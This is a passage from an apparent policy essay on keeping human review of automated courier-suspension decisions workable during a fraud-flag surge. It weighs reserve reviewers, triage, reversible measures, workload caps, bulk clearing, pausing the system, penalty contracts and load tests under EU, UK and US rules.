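Three days is too short to recruit and train a fraud reviewer, so the premise about staffing holds for anyone the platform hires after the incident begins, but it is weaker for people the platform trained the year before.

A full reserve would be very expensive. If the platform employed 360 extra reviewers all year for one three-day incident, it would need them on less than 1% of the days it paid for. A partial reserve is much more realistic. If the platform trains 120 employees from other departments and moves them to reviews when the incident starts, the team can handle 4,800 cases a day. A backlog of 21,600 cases still builds up over the three days, but if the extra reviewers stay on, the team clears it in six days instead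 of 162. The last courier flagged in the incident waits about four and a half days.

The reservists need practice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that overseers of automated work can lose the skills they need to check it. They suggest keeping some decisions for people to make themselves. If each of the 120 reservists practised for half a day a month, the platform would lose 60 working days a month.

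No law discussed here forbids a reserve of reviewers, and an authority might ask for one under the Platform Work Directive, which requires "sufficient human resources". A reserve leaves few couriers without review, but it takes staff from other work. If the reservists normally answer couriers' calls, the helpline will be short-staffed when thousands of couriers are calling.

Reserves also work better against a short surge than against steady growth. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if the work grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years. The platform's 40 reviewers have so little spare capacity that they would be overwhelmed in about eight months if ordinary flags grew at that rate.

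### Reviewing the most doubtful tenth

The platform could instead use triage, sending reviewers only the 1,200 flags that look most doubtful. Each flag would get the full 12 minutes, and no queue would form.

Under UK law, the other 10,800 suspensions would be solely automated. The platform would owe those couriers the usual safeguards, so people would still have to review some of the suspensions when couriers complained. Article 22 of the GDPR would allow the suspensions only under one of its exceptions, and the Platform Work Directive wouldn't allow them at all. The same triage becomes lawful under all three laws if the platform keeps unreviewed accounts open.

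Reid and colleagues recommend automating only low-risk, reversible actions and leaving those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain to people. Suspending someone's livelihood is hard to describe as low-risk and reversible, even when the fraud score is high.

If the platform does automatically suspend the couriers whose flags aren't reviewed, triage protects couriers only when it sends enough of the wrong flags to reviewers. In the real wave of fraud, hurried reviewers who see every flag and catch 30% of the errors would catch 180 of the 600 wrong flags. Careful reviewers who see only the most doubtful tenth of flags and catch 80% of the errors would match that only if their tenth contained 225 wrong flags, nearly four times as many as a random tenth would.

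Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gives some reason to doubt that a model's own scores can be trusted to decide which cases go to a person. She had eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But when she referred every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration. On the platform, those shares would be 108 and 4,920 cases a day.

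Part of this spread comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. In some configurations, the software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. A deployer could easily extract scores the same way without knowing how much this changed the reviewers' workload.

Comparing several models wouldn't find every error either. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Even among the questions on which all eight agreed, Yorke found that about a fifth of the answers differed from the human coding. If only disagreements went to reviewers, a courier's case would never reach one when every model made the same error. Yorke didn't test fraud detection or observe any reviewers, so her percentages shouldn't be applied to the platform, but models used there could also share errors.

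### Measures that the platform can undo

Hurried review is harmful mainly because its mistakes take effect immediately. If the platform can contain a suspected fraud with something milder than suspension, its reviewers can take their time.

The platform could let the courier keep working while it holds the payment for the disputed order or asks for a photograph at each delivery. Some fraud would continue, and even a short delay in pay would cause serious difficulty for a few couriers. The platform probably doesn't know who they are.

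EU rules apply even to short suspensions, as Uber's fine showed. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend, so automatic suspension is unlawful even if a prompt and thorough review follows.

Mondaq treats approving a decision in advance and reversing it afterwards as different controls. The platform can restore a courier's account and pay compensation, but by then the courier may have missed a rent deadline.

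In the UK, a milder measure such as holding one payment could still fall outside the rules on automated decisions if it has no significant effect on the courier.

### A cap on cases admitted to review

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes that an institution fix the total time its reviewers spend on cases, say 100 hours a week, and carry over unfinished work. The institution should use its own records to set the limit below the workload at which errors begin to rise. Software estimates how much work each submission will cause by counting features such as pages, patent claims and references. The estimate leaves out the submission's quality, because an automated judgement of quality could be wrong and a human one would use up reviewers' limited time.

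People who stay within an allowance join the queue directly. Those who send more, or send unusually heavy submissions, must prove who they are and then spend their own time waiting for each extra one. The design uses waiting time instead of a fee so that a rich company can't buy its way through.

The cap guarantees that reviewers never work beyond the limit. It doesn't guarantee a short queue. For that, the institution must also control how much work it admits, and if demand keeps growing by a constant percentage, the share it can admit must shrink towards zero:

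admitted share = review capacity ÷ total demand

If demand equals capacity today and grows by 30% a year while capacity stays fixed, the institution can admit about 27% of the work after five years and about 7% after ten. During the platform's incident, when demand is ten times capacity, the platform can admit 10%.

In a simulation, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The simulation's input ranges were assumptions, and most of the benefit disappeared if submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years. The paper presents the cap as a way to gain time. It also argues that overload will ration review anyway, through delay and carelessness, and that an open rule at least lets people see and challenge how the rationing works.

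The model fits a patent office better than the platform, because the platform's own software produces the flags. The platform can therefore cap flags at 1,200 a day and leave every other account open. None of the three laws in the table prevents this. Some fraud would then go undetected, which would harm restaurants and customers as well as the company.

A cap on couriers' complaints is much harder to defend, because even if it keeps each review careful, a queue that runs past the legal deadlines for an answer breaks the law. Making people wait would also hurt a suspended courier more than almost anyone else. Institutions open to the public have also met resistance to such limits. The US patent office adopted a cap on the number of claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

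### One decision for a shared fault

If a broken location feed caused 11,000 of the day's 12,000 flags, reviewers could examine a random sample of 100 flags instead of judging all 11,000 separately. The sample would take 20 hours, a twelfth of the team's daily capacity. If most of the sample shows the same bad data, someone with enough authority can clear every account the feed affected. Reid and colleagues suggest giving overseers software that searches and groups records, which would make such a pattern easier to find.

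The law treats favourable and unfavourable group decisions very differently. A platform can clear wrongly flagged couriers in bulk because doing so harms nobody whom these laws protect. But confirming 3,000 suspensions with one click raises the same problem as Cigna's batches.

Clearing accounts in bulk also clears any real fraudsters whose flags depended on the same feed. The platform can limit this by correcting the data, running the system again and reviewing the accounts it still flags. Couriers wrongly flagged for some other reason are most at risk, because the platform may assume it has already fixed the mistakes.

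This remedy would have done more than extra reviewers to help the Michigan claimants whose wages the agency had averaged. It does not help in a real wave of fraud, where each of the 600 mistakes may have a different cause.

### Stopping the system

Every law discussed here lets a deployer switch the system off, and Article 26 of the AI Act, once it applies, will sometimes require the deployer to do so.

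Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. When cases exceed it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important work or bring in more reviewers. On the platform, the rule might stop new suspensions once the queue is longer than one day's work, so nobody would have to persuade a manager to stop them during an incident.

Stopping the system leaves suspended couriers locked out unless the platform also restores their accounts, and it protects fraud victims least of all. If a public agency stops its system, busy officials have to do the work, so the agency might reasonably let the system keep approving simple claims and stop it only from refusing them.

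Even with these remedies, the platform's 40 reviewers can't properly decide each case if it suspends 12,000 accounts in a day. The sceptics are right about that, and where flags have many different causes, only a large reserve of reviewers would change it. But their conclusion that oversight can't be kept up doesn't follow for a deployer that is willing to let some fraud continue while couriers wait for a decision. Deployers still have a reason to rush the reviews, because doing so saves them money while the couriers bear most of the harm from mistakes.

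### Making a promise of oversight expensive to break

Penalties could change those incentives, but only if someone can detect poor oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this problem for companies that sell AI-supported services and promise capable human backup. A customer can check that the supplier appointed and trained someone, but can't easily check whether that person would catch a serious error.

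Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, looks at contracts in which the supplier promises to pay a large sum if the service fails and the customer can prove it. The promise is informative if a supplier with good people can afford to make it and one without them can't. It must be large enough to compensate the customer even though some failures will go unproven, small enough for the supplier to pay, and small enough for a court to enforce. The smallest promise that works, as a multiple of the contract's value, is:

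required multiple = 1 ÷ [chance of proving a failure × (1 − shared error)]

"Shared error" measures how far the system and its checker make the same mistakes because they use the same underlying AI model. If a customer can prove 85% of failures and there is no shared error, the promised payment must be about 1.2 times the contract's value. If shared error is 0.5, it must be nearly 2.4 times. If a court enforces only compensation for the actual loss, a multiple of 1, the promise is useless unless the customer is certain to prove a failure.

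English courts may enforce an agreed sum larger than the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. In the model, a court accepts human backup as a legitimate interest only if promises of this kind would work at the multiple the market expects. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. With Bauer's figures for England, the expected multiple settles at 1 if it starts below 1.77 and at 4 if it starts above.

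If suppliers' funds and insurance cover less than 1.77 times the contract's value for long enough, the expected multiple falls to 1 and stays there even after the insurance returns. In one simulation, with cover at 1.5 times the contract's value, restoring the insurance could no longer reverse the fall from the third period on. A lapse of a single period had no lasting effect.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that suppliers always write the largest penalty the law might allow and that courts enforce it either in full or only up to the actual loss. Bauer based the figures on legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from contract data. He knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest. The model also leaves out surges and regulators' fines. A courier who has to accept the platform's terms can't negotiate a penalty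 clause.

The formula is still useful for thinking about proof. During an incident, a platform might add a second AI system to check the first one's flags. If both use the same underlying model, they may produce the same wrong suspensions, and the matching results would make the errors harder to expose. Larger penalties wouldn't help much then. Someone would need independent evidence of how well the reviewers perform.

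### A load test before the incident

A load test could provide that evidence. On an ordinary day, the platform would give reviewers as many cases as they would get in an incident, with known errors among them, and count how many of the errors they catch.

Reid and colleagues describe most of the method in their guidance on AI agents. As in airport screening, the organisation inserts known errors. If it uses past cases, people with enough time and resources first establish the right answers. The organisation then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under the workload they would face in real use.

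The delivery platform could run the test with four of its 40 reviewers. Each reviewer would face 300 cases a day during the incident, so the four would need 1,200 test cases a day between them. The other 36 could handle the ordinary 1,000 flags. Over three days, the four would see 3,600 cases, including 180 known errors if 5% of the flags were wrong, as in the real wave of fraud. The platform should repeat the test with a batch in which 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, to find out how soon anyone reports a fault.

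The test should run for all three days, because a one-hour exercise would miss fatigue. Testing four people can't show how long cases would wait with a team of forty, so the platform would have to calculate the team's waiting times from the measured review times, or occasionally test everyone.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, lists several indicators that would also suit fraud reviews. The record suggested below draws on these and on the indicators from Reid and colleagues.

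| Measure | What to compare it with | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inserted errors caught | The same reviewers' share at normal volume | A sharp fall under load |
| Share of flags overruled | The known share of wrong flags | Almost no overrides when many flags are wrong |
| Typical time per case | The time a competent reviewer needs | Most cases closed well below it |
| Age of the oldest case | The legal deadline or the harm from waiting | Cases that pass the limit |
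| Backlog at the end of each day | The team's spare capacity | A queue that will take weeks to clear |
| Errors caught without the system's help | The same reviewers' earlier results | Declining skill |

The measures need to be read together. A reviewer who rejects 5% of flags when 5% are wrong may have rejected correct flags and approved incorrect ones. A short queue is a bad sign if the team kept it short by approving everything.

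Like other tests with inserted errors, this one may make reviewers more careful than usual, and it can't cover failures that nobody thought to include. A poor result would still be hard to dismiss, and the platform could use it to set the point at which the system must pause.

### Who could require one

Several existing duties could support a demand for a load test. When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an authority could argue that a provider or deployer can't know whether people can "effectively" oversee a system, or have the "necessary support", without testing them at realistic volumes. Under the Platform Work Directive, an authority could ask a platform how it knows that its human resources are sufficient. The US memorandum already requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide suitable human oversight. But an agency could read the testing requirement as covering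 only the AI, not the reviewers.

Among regulators, the Dutch data protection authority comes closest to recommending a full load test. It advises organisations to establish review times before launch and to plant false outputs among real cases, but its guidance isn't binding and doesn't include a test at surge volume. The Australian report comes closer to a full load test, but it is advice commissioned by a government department and creates no duty.

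Official documents also give little detail on how cases reach a reviewer. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight, but their reporting requirements don't consistently cover the rules that determine which outputs go to a person. A public body could therefore report that its system is accurate and its team is trained without revealing that a small change to a threshold would multiply the team's work.

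No regulator appears to have ordered a deployer to test its reviewers at surge volumes. Green's proposal would require government agencies to produce evidence about their reviewers, and let the public examine it, before adopting an algorithm. The proposal covers only those agencies, so the delivery platform could still choose never to run the test.
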